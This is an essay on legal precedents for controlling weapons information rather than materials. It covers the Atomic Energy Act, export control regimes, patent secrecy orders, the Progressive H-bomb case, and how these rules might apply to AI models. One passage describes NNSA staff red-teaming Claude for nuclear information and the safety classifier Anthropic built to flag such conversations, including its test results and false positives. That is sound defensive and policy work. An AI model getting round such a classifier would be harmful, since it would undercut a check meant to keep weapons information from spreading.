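# Legal precedents for controlling weapons-relevant information rather than materials

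## What it means to control information instead of materials

Most law against the spread of weapons governs physical things such as enriched uranium, the chemical precursors of nerve agents, rocket motors and machine tools. A smaller body of law governs information about weapons, including designs, formulas, software and practical know-how. The United States began controlling atomic information by statute in 1946. Export regulations, informal agreements among supplier countries and a UN Security Council resolution followed. In 2025 and 2026, the US government tried twice to control artificial intelligence models themselves.

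Governments control information as well as hardware because hardware alone is often of limited use. Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta point out in *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing* that many controlled goods are far less useful without the software, technical data and assistance that go with them. But someone with a complete set of bomb drawings still cannot build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, so governments have never had to rely on secrecy alone to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

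### How information differs from material

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by weighing it. If a plant's books show a hundred kilograms and the scale shows ninety-eight, the plant has to explain the difference. Information cannot be checked this way, because copying it leaves the original in place. If a spy photographs a drawing, its owner may never learn of the theft. Nobody can say how many copies exist, so a government that seizes one cannot tell whether it has seized the last. A competent person working independently may also reach the same result, because the physics and chemistry are the same in every country.

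Rules written for materials fit information badly. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), on weapons of mass destruction, requires every state to account for weapons-related materials, protect them physically and police its borders for them, and a footnote defines those materials to include technology. A state can do all of this for a drum of chemicals. It can also lock up documents that contain a formula, but it has no stock of the formula to count, and border guards cannot see it leave by email. Héau and Brockmann (2024), in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, conclude that national authorities need other enforcement methods because customs officers cannot inspect intangible transfers before they arrive.

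Some information is much harder to copy than a drawing. Héau and Brockmann separate technical data, such as blueprints and formulas, from technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Assistance often carries what scholars call tacit knowledge, which people acquire through apprenticeship and practice and cannot get from a book alone. Missile programs need a good deal of this knowledge, so a leaked blueprint may help a foreign program less than it seems to. A government that wants to stop the know-how from spreading therefore has to consider engineers and professors as well as documents.

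### Holding, transferring and publishing

A law can forbid people to hold or create information, transfer it to particular people, or publish it to everyone. Each prohibition requires different enforcement, as in a school guarding next week's exam paper. If the school bans pupils from holding the questions, teachers have to search bags, and they will miss a pupil who memorized the questions or guessed them from old papers. If it bans staff from passing the paper to pupils, it can number the copies, record who signed for each, and question those people when twenty pupils make the same odd mistake. If someone plans to pin the paper to the noticeboard, the school has to stop him beforehand, because punishing him and setting a new exam won't make pupils forget the questions they read.

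Few laws restrict what a private person may know or work out. The clearest American example is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes a category of nuclear information, called Restricted Data, secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it.

Governments control weapons-relevant information mainly through export law, which restricts its transfer. A control list is the published list of items, software and technology whose export needs a license, which is the government's advance permission for a particular export. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. An exporter can transfer technology or software tangibly, for example on a memory stick in a suitcase, or intangibly, with no object crossing a border, by email, download, speech or demonstration. *Export of technology*, the UK government's guidance for exporters, states that the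 exporter needs a license either way.

American export rules also cover conversations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology by talking or writing to a foreigner about it, or by letting the foreigner examine an item that reveals it. The law treats a release inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export") to the foreigner's own country.

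Governments police the sharing of information mostly after it happens, and mostly through paperwork. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, recommended in its *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) that companies, universities and individuals keep records of what controlled technology they transferred under license, when, and to whom. Officials would inspect the records, run regular compliance checks, monitor those they suspected of unlicensed transfers, and punish offenders. The group also encouraged companies and universities to police themselves with their own compliance programs and export control officers. This approach depends heavily on the honesty of the people being regulated, because someone who smuggles files will not record the transfer.

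Even an honest company can export controlled information illegally. Héau and Brockmann describe 3D Systems, an American 3D printing firm that made spacecraft parts and military electronics for contractors. According to the US government's charges, between 2012 and 2019 its employees emailed controlled design files to a subsidiary in China to get price quotes and carry out print jobs. The company then backed up the emails to a server in Germany, which was another unlicensed export. Investigators got their first leads from a customer's voluntary disclosure and an agent's outreach visit to the firm. The government alleged 151 violations, and in 2023 the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million. The case documents show no intention to help anyone's missile program. The penalties may well have made other firms more careful, but they could not undo the transfer of the files.

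Such cases are a skewed sample. Héau and Brockmann collected 22 on missile-related transfers and relied heavily on American ones, partly because US law covers more and US authorities prosecute and publicize more. The public record also omits transfers that nobody noticed.

### The regimes and their legal force

Three sets of US rules carry the force of law. The first, the Atomic Energy Act, is a statute. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces the Act's definition of that term, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List and related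 technical data. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines this data as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify such an item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, listed in the bureau's Commerce Control List.

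The international supplier groups impose no legal obligations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War export committee, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, its 42 states agree on common lists by consensus, and each then decides alone whether to permit a given transfer. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, does the same for missiles, drones and the software and technology behind them. It now has 35 members and describes itself as an informal political understanding with no provisions for verifying compliance. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and its *Introduction* says that participants also "do not undertake any legally binding obligations". The chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026) counts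 42 countries and the European Union as participants, and records that the June 2026 meeting discussed both intangible transfers and artificial intelligence.

An agreement in one of these groups binds exporters only after a government writes it into national law, which takes time. Wassenaar's members agreed on a set of list changes in December 2005, and the American rule that added them to the Commerce Control List is dated September 2006 (Justia, *Industry and Security Bureau September 7, 2006*, 2006). A nine-month delay is tolerable for machine tools. Because the groups decide by consensus, any member can also block a change, and Russia belongs to both Wassenaar and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

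Lists also miss items that nobody has thought to add. For this reason, the missile regime's members added a catch-all clause in 2003 that lets a government require a license for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for use with a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. But Héau and Brockmann note that a government must know of a transfer to send this warning, and for intangible transfers that usually requires a tip from its intelligence services.

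Resolution 1540 is the exception among the international instruments. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) describes it as legally binding on all UN member states. The resolution requires each state to have export controls and penalties but lets the state draft them.

### Published information and prior restraint

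Nearly all of these controls have a public-domain exemption, which excludes information already published or lawfully released to the public. For ITAR, the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists the usual routes into the public domain: books, periodicals, patents, open conferences in the United States, websites without access controls, and other releases that the US government has authorized. ITAR's definition of technical data also excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The Wassenaar and missile lists exempt both public-domain information and basic scientific research. Héau and Brockmann doubt that the research exemption is easy to apply in a field like hypersonic missiles, where much of the work looks fundamental but the researchers have an application in mind.

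Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the Commerce Department's version of the rule exempting public information, unclassified technology or software is no longer controlled once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a US national laboratory's summary for its staff, lists posting on the open internet as one way to meet this standard. The exemption is sensible but has an odd result, because an engineer may need a license to email a file to one colleague abroad but, apart from some exceptions in the rule, not to send the same file after its owner has posted it publicly online.

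To close this gap, a government has to stop the posting, but in the United States the doctrine of prior restraint limits its power to do so. A prior restraint is a legal order or permit requirement that stops speech before publication. Under the English licensing system, which expired in 1695, printers needed approval from state or church authorities to publish anything. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* traces the American idea of a free press to the struggle against that system. The Supreme Court now applies a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War, a case the First Amendment Encyclopedia uses to illustrate the doctrine.

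Export licensing requires exporters to get the government's permission first. This is unremarkable when the export is a lathe, but when it is a text, or something a court is willing to treat as a text, the requirement looks much like the English press licensing that lapsed in 1695.

### What a ban on AI could reach

A government that wanted to prohibit an AI capability could restrict four things: model weights, source code, training methods, and hosted access. Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system. Source code is the human-readable program that developers use to train and run a model. Training methods are the techniques for producing a capable model, some written down in papers and others known only to the people who use them. Hosted access is the use of a model over the internet while its weights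 stay on the developer's servers.

The older legal categories fit model weights, source code and training methods unevenly. Weights are about as easy to copy as information can be, and a thief needs much less tacit knowledge to run a model than its developers needed to build it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) already covers source code by name. It treats releasing controlled source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but not releasing object code, the machine-readable version. Training methods resemble the know-how that export law calls technology. Researchers have published many of them, which would put those under the public-domain exemption, and a capable team elsewhere may discover the rest independently.

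Export controls fit hosted access worst, because the software never moves. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a lobby group for the technology industry, argued that a company offering software over the internet exports nothing, because customers use the program but never receive its code. It cited US advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 and British guidance to the same effect. The group has an interest in this conclusion, but it seems right on the narrow point. Its argument only concerns the spread of code, though, and someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model doesn't need the code. Héau and Brockmann note, however, that moving controlled technical data through a cloud service can be a controlled transfer if the upload and the download happen in different countries, even between branches of one company. So a hosted model that sent such data to a user abroad might well cause an export even if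 its weights never left the country.

Hosted access is probably also the easiest of the four to police, because the developer can keep a record of users and cut off their access. Access can't be cut off once someone has downloaded the weights.

Eighty years of controls on weapons information are the nearest thing to a test of whether a government can enforce a prohibition on a capability that exists as files, methods and remote access. The important questions in each case are which act the government tried to restrict, how it expected to learn of a breach, and whether the information stayed where the government wanted it.

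## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act became law on August 1, 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have restricted only technical information related to nuclear science, not the basic science itself. But Congress had trouble separating the two, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, and during its deliberations news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. The final Act restricted nearly all nuclear information and gave control to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose secrecy powers now belong to the Department of Energy.

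### How the Act works

The definition of Restricted Data, now in 42 U.S.C. § 2014(y), covers nuclear material and nuclear energy as well as weapons. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, largely because it wanted an American nuclear power industry, and companies could not design reactors without access to secret information. Congress barely changed the definition, apart from adding the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, but it did change the test for release. The 1946 Act let the AEC release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" national security. The 1954 test, in 42 U.S.C. § 2162, is whether publication would pose an "undue risk", which leaves officials more room for judgment. The same section requires them to keep Restricted Data under continuous review to see what they can release.

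The Energy and Defense Departments can agree to move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons out of Restricted Data and into a class called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The U.S. Code now also provides for returning weapon-design information to Restricted Data.

Restricted Data is secret from its creation, so no official has to decide that information belongs in the category. On the traditional reading of the Act, the government can only remove information from it. Ordinary classification, by contrast, rests on presidential orders and takes effect only when an authorized official decides that information should be secret. It also covers only information in which the government has a stake. President Carter's 1978 order, which the House Committee on Government Operations quoted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980),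 barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it. Most ordinary secrets also come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, whereas Restricted Data stays secret until the government declassifies it.

Working out a bomb design privately does not violate the Act, but passing it on does, and Quist notes that the designer might not even be allowed to keep it without a security clearance. Under section 2274, the maximum sentence for communicating Restricted Data is life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years if the person only had reason to believe it would have that effect. Section 2277 requires no such intent, but it applies only to people with a tie to the government, such as officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees, and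 the penalty is a fine. An outsider who publishes out of curiosity or principle is therefore hard to convict. The government's main recourse against such a person is section 2280, which lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction before the disclosure happens, as he did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

By Quist's count, that was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. It usually relied on requests instead. In March 1950, for example, the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed.

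### Centrifuges, laser fusion and SILEX

The Act began to affect private companies once they saw commercial potential in nuclear energy. The first difficult case was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped develop a simple and reliable version while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, the AEC brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing, then recruited him to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. His success there suggested that a country might someday enrich uranium without the vast plants the United States had built.

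By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had centrifuge reports from Union Carbide and General Electric and wanted to keep the technology secret, but West Germany and the Netherlands did not want to classify their own programs. The AEC's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960) discussed working jointly with the two countries, and even declassifying the American program. Secretary of State Christian Herter pressed for an understanding with the allies on secrecy, though the AEC's chairman, John McCone, initially had doubts about the idea. The negotiations leaked, and on October 11 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story that, as the National Security Archive notes, helped make the centrifuge's potential known around the world.

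The AEC had an easier time at home. Since 1955 it had issued access permits, which let companies see Restricted Data with civilian uses. Four companies held permits for their own commercial centrifuge research, so the AEC knew about the work from the start. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked all four to stop, and they did.

KMS Industries, a Michigan company, did better. It came to laser fusion through Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. The AEC had sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968, and he came back enthusiastic about lasers, but according to Scienceline the AEC was not interested. With government money he then modeled what happens when a laser strikes a small sphere of hydrogen fuel. He expected the laser to heat the fuel, but in the model it also compressed the fuel, which gave off large numbers of neutrons, a sign of fusion.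 The compression made the result sensitive because hydrogen bombs also depend on it.

The government learned of the finding when Brueckner told the AEC's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents (Wellerstein 2008, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*). In 1969 AEC security officials told him his work was classified and he had to stop. Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, encouraged him to take the matter to the commissioners, and Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman, eventually let KMS do the research, largely with private money. The company had to follow the AEC's security rules and leave classified details out of its announcements. Letters in Brueckner's papers suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen who had never worked on military lasers. In May 1974 KMS produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to the GAO, the auditing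 agency of Congress.

The arrangement favored the government's own scientists. In 1972 a group from Livermore, the California weapons laboratory, published a paper containing material that Brueckner could not publish because it was classified. He filed for one of his patents in 1970 and received it in 1981. In 2008 he recalled the AEC as strict but fair and thought it had delayed him by only a few months, though Wellerstein remarks that the letters from the time give a different impression. The project seems to have failed for technical reasons rather than because of secrecy. By Brueckner's own account, the early calculations had underestimated the necessary laser energy by a factor of a thousand.

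KMS is an imperfect example of an outsider discovering a state secret by chance, because Brueckner had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. A scientist there later accused him of stealing the laboratories' ideas. He denied that, but conceded that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his designs.

Silex Systems, a Sydney company with no such history, developed the SILEX process for enriching uranium with lasers. The US government already knew about the work, because USEC, the American enrichment company, began paying for its development in 1996, and the United States and Australia signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Silex kept its commercial rights and continued its work under the security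 rules of both countries, and American regulators licensed a plant based on the process in 2012. American secrecy rules have little force in Australia by themselves, but this one held because Australia also classified the technology and Silex wanted American customers.

In all three cases the government found out because the inventor was already dealing with it. Such cases are also the most likely to leave a record. An inventor who never applied for a permit, a patent or a government contract would not appear in that record.

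The Secretary made the SILEX determination under regulations that the Energy Department published in 1998, as 10 CFR Part 1045. For privately generated information to count as Restricted Data, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must make that determination in writing and cannot delegate it. This sensibly protects private researchers, who otherwise might break the law without notice that their work was secret. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the statute, because if the information was secret from its creation, the Secretary has nothing to decide. Quist sees the same problem in a nearby passage, under which officials are not to classify nuclear information when they significantly doubt the need. He doubts that the Act gives them this discretion. In practice, the rule has moved private nuclear research closer to ordinary classification, except that a cabinet officer makes the decision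 instead of the usual official.

### Secrecy orders on patents

A private inventor is much more likely to encounter the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers every field of technology. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends those that raise concerns to defense agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025), and the office cannot grant a patent while the order lasts. Some orders forbid only export, while others require the inventor to lock the application away and tell nobody. An inventor who discloses the invention in violation of an order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

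The current list of subjects is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the 1971 edition, which included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats, whose inventors would have little reason to expect the Navy to contact them about a patent application.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article that has evidently been updated since, gives 6,543 for 2025. It isn't an official source, but its counts of 102 new orders and 30 removals account exactly for the increase. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors, whom officials call "John Does", received 25 new orders in fiscal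 2023 and none in 2024.

Inventors can claim compensation, but few do. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. It called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In 2015 two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The committee also found that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, or tested the Act against the First Amendment. Nestor thinks that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, and that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear that argument.

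The system works as well as it does because a patent application is a complete description of an invention that the government can easily seize. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's special ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story". An inventor who files before publishing gives the government this description before anyone else has read it. But he may also publish first, and a secrecy order protects little once the invention has appeared in a foreign journal. American patent law lets him file for a period after publication, and Nestor argues that a 2013 reform widened these exceptions, particularly for disclosures abroad.

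### Did nuclear secrecy slow anyone down?

The best evidence that withholding information can hinder a rival's weapons program comes from before the Act. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to withhold their results on uranium fission so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them. The attempt failed that year, partly because the leading French group did not cooperate. By 1940 American scientists were holding back important papers, and in June they set up a committee, without government pressure, to review nuclear research before publication. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks their program might have gone very differently if they had seen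 the American result. This is speculation, and the Germans had other difficulties, but it is a plausible example of a single withheld fact leaving a rival with a damaging error, at a time when only a few laboratories in the world could have corrected it.

By the 1960s much more was public. From 1964 to 1967, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far the remaining secrecy protected the design of a weapon. The "Nth country" was whichever state might be next to build a bomb. The laboratory recruited three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, with no more than two working at a time, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified sources. When they needed experimental data, they described the experiment they would have run, and laboratory staff gave them the likely result. They chose the more difficult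 of the two basic types of bomb. After about three person-years of work they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

The experiment strongly suggests that by 1967 secrecy about basic bomb design was no great obstacle to a state with a few good physicists. It did not show that the physicists could have built a bomb, because they did not have to obtain plutonium or uranium, machine any parts, or carry out the experiments whose results Livermore gave them. The participants were also trained physicists with good libraries, so the study did not test what amateurs could do. They already knew that a bomb could be built, which nobody knew for certain when Szilard began his campaign.

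Forty years later, Switzerland struggled to destroy nuclear weapon designs stored on computers. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Swiss investigators found the weapon designs in files seized from the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for the network. The Swiss government decided in 2007 to destroy the material and announced in May 2008 that it had done so. That September, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that much of the network's sensitive information had existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. In 2009 the Swiss disclosed that copies of some of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutors' own archives. The government could not be sure it had destroyed every copy in its own buildings,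 and it could not count any that Khan's associates or customers might have kept.

Some analysts reply that none of this mattered very much, because fissile material is harder to get than a design. This argument has considerable merit. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and only a few percent to the laboratory that designed the bombs. Libya bought weapon drawings and centrifuge equipment from Khan's network, but when it gave up its program in 2003, it had no usable quantity of enriched uranium and was far from having a weapon.

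But making the material also takes knowledge, which is why the Act restricts information about its production as well as about bombs. Khan's designs gave Pakistan a route to enriched uranium that it would have had trouble finding alone, and this failure of secrecy had large consequences. Even so, Pakistan needed years of work and many imported parts to turn the designs into a plant, and Libya failed to build one even though it had both designs and parts. Secrecy probably caused some delay, and more when other controls forced a buyer to search for equipment and uranium too. According to the National Security Archive, the AEC's staff already thought in 1960 that classification could limit the spread of only the latest centrifuge advances, and they also wanted safeguards on exported machines and controls on the uranium trade.

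### Restricted Data and AI models

On a plain reading, the definition of Restricted Data covers a weapon design generated by an AI model just as it covers one written by a physicist. The 1998 regulation refers to information "privately generated by persons", and it is unclear whether this would require the Secretary of Energy to rule on a model's output before anyone had to treat it as secret. A user at home could in principle produce Restricted Data by accident, without realizing it.

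This creates a problem for anyone testing a model. A developer who wants to prevent it from giving out nuclear secrets needs to know what the secrets are. But most of the company's staff have no clearance, and an official who marked the model's answers right or wrong for them would be disclosing Restricted Data. Independent researchers are worse off, because they can't tell whether a worrying answer is correct, and if it is, they may not be able to publish their evidence.

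Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described one way around this. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile for the Energy Department, spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about reactors or medicine, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. To protect users' privacy, the two sides tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the program. Anthropic announced the work in August 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), and by then was already running the classifier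 on a share of Claude's traffic.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts it at just over 300 prompts. The three percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly eighty, were harmless. A program that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on eighty of them a little under half the time. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognized these as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught test prompts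 from its own staff, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot might recite a classified document. But the physicists at Livermore produced a credible design from the open literature without access to nuclear secrets, and a sufficiently capable model might help a user do the same. The user would still need the uranium, which is a better reason than Khlaaf's to think the danger is limited.

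Her premise will not hold for every model. *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (June 2026) announced the National Nuclear Security Administration's first cloud system authorized enterprise-wide to process Restricted Data up to the Secret level. The agency built the system with Amazon Web Services, and the first users will include projects from the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science. If a laboratory trains a model on Restricted Data, the weights would presumably be Restricted Data too, since someone who had them might be able to extract the training data. The government could then protect that model under its existing rules for secret documents, with cleared staff and closed networks, but those rules don't control a model that a private company trains on public sources.

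## The Progressive case: stopping a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a private writer with no security clearance from publishing what he had pieced together about the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had a circulation of about 40,000. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, believed that official secrecy kept Americans from debating nuclear weapons, and in 1978 they asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to look into it. Morland had taken only a few science courses in college. He spent six months reading, touring weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials, then wrote a description of how the bomb works. Day thought printing it would dispel the weapon's mystique.

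### How the article reached the court

In February 1979 Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons. In *Born Secret*, their book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that the draft contained serious technical errors and none of the measurements a builder would need. Some of its ideas were new to them and seemed plausible, but they could not tell how closely it matched a real warhead. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a development program costing billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publishing it, though they thought Morland could make his case against secrecy with much less detail. One of them, George Stanford, worried that it might prompt some country to begin research it would not otherwise have pursued.

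Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Energy Department. The editors also submitted the article to the department. According to the findings of fact in Warren's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), their copy arrived on February 27 with a letter from Day asking it to verify the article's technical accuracy.

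On March 2 an assistant secretary of energy told the editors that parts of the article were Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created. He offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could publish the rest. The editors' lawyer replied on March 7 that they would publish the whole article unless a court stopped them, and the government sued the next day. The federal judge in Madison withdrew from the case, which went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary order against publication. The restraint lasted six months, though the *New York Times* had at first thought that a week or two would be tolerable for a monthly magazine.

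### Judge Warren's reasoning

The government wanted a preliminary injunction, which would last until the court reached a final decision. It had to show that it would probably win and that publication would cause irreparable harm. It also had to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Warren relied on affidavits (sworn written statements). He rejected a suggestion that he appoint independent experts, because he thought they would only add more conflicting opinions.

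Warren found that some of the article's contents were public, but that it also included ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in print. Hans Bethe, the physicist whose article *Scientific American* had cut at the government's request in 1950, now supported the government and swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren added that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts. He thought a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner, though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time.

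The argument about skill is weaker than it looks, because any country able to build a hydrogen bomb would have physicists far better trained than Morland. But Rathjens had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. The difficulty of assembling the information was probably somewhere between what the magazine and the government claimed.

Warren held that the Act's ban on communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data covers printing an article in a magazine, and that the law was not too vague. He also held that the editors had reason to believe the article would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

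Warren thought the magazine's case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on a secret history of the Vietnam War. That history described past events, the government had shown little risk from it beyond embarrassment, and the government could now rely on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act. He also held that the government had met the test two justices set in the 1971 ruling, which he described as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm" to the country, so he would have granted the injunction even without the Act. He compared publishing the design to publishing troop movements in wartime, something the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could prevent.

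Justice Stewart's version of the test required that disclosure "will surely result" in the damage. Warren formally found that the damage would be direct and immediate, but his reasons mostly concern what the article "could" do. A country that read it in the spring of 1979 would still have needed a large industry and probably years of work to build a hydrogen bomb. Speeding up such a program is a real harm, but it is hard to call it certain or immediate.

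Warren justified the injunction by what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken injunction would restrict press freedom, which a later court could restore, but mistakenly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. This is a sensible way to weigh catastrophic risks, but it is a much looser test than Stewart's. A government could use it against almost any publication with a small chance of contributing to a disaster.

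Finally, Warren separated technical detail from political debate. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb to argue about nuclear policy, and the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages. The Argonne physicists had told the magazine something similar in February. But part of Morland's political argument was that an ordinary person could discover the supposed secret, and he could not prove this without printing what he had found.

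Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The editors rejected the offer. According to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, their lawyer said they would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren granted the injunction on March 26, 1979.

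### The defense and the library shelves

The defense argued mainly that the information was already public. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that a competent physicist could work it out from an encyclopedia article. The government replied that nobody had published the pieces together before. In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, objected that every invention combines known facts. He wrote that the government's theory would also have allowed it to stop a Princeton student's well-publicized thesis on how to make an atomic bomb.

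Goodale also doubted that the Act applied to magazines. It made it a crime to "communicate" Restricted Data but did not use the word "publish". In the Pentagon Papers case, the trial judge had held that similar wording in the Espionage Act did not cover publication, and Justice Douglas had agreed. Warren said only that he was convinced the Atomic Energy Act's wording included publishing in a magazine.

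The magazine also argued that the statute was too vague. A criminal law is supposed to tell people in advance what it forbids, but a writer working from library books cannot know when his notes have become Restricted Data, since the government cannot show him the secrets he must avoid. This objection is strong for most writers, but it was weaker for Morland and his editors because officials had told them in early March that parts of the article were secret.

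The defense found its best evidence after the injunction. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union discovered a 1956 report on weapons development on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory. The government had declassified it by mistake, along with a similar report from 1958. In June the government agreed that the 1958 report revealed all three ideas that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. According to the defense, the public had been able to read the reports for several years.

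On June 15 Warren refused to lift the injunction. In his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979), he held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and said that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them. He also dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the same ideas as vague and speculative. Together, these rulings left almost no way for the secret to count as public.

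### How the lawsuit spread the information

Until the government sued, Morland's description was an amateur's guess. Officials then stated in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. The Argonne physicists say nobody could have deduced this from public information. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that the article would have been almost useless to another country without official confirmation. If so, the government's confirmation may have done more damage than Morland's research.

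Any censor who objects to particular passages risks this effect, because readers can infer from the objection which passages are accurate and important. Day had asked the Energy Department to check the article, and by suing, the government in effect did much of that checking. In hindsight, it might have been safer for the government to say nothing and let the magazine publish the article as one more unverified theory.

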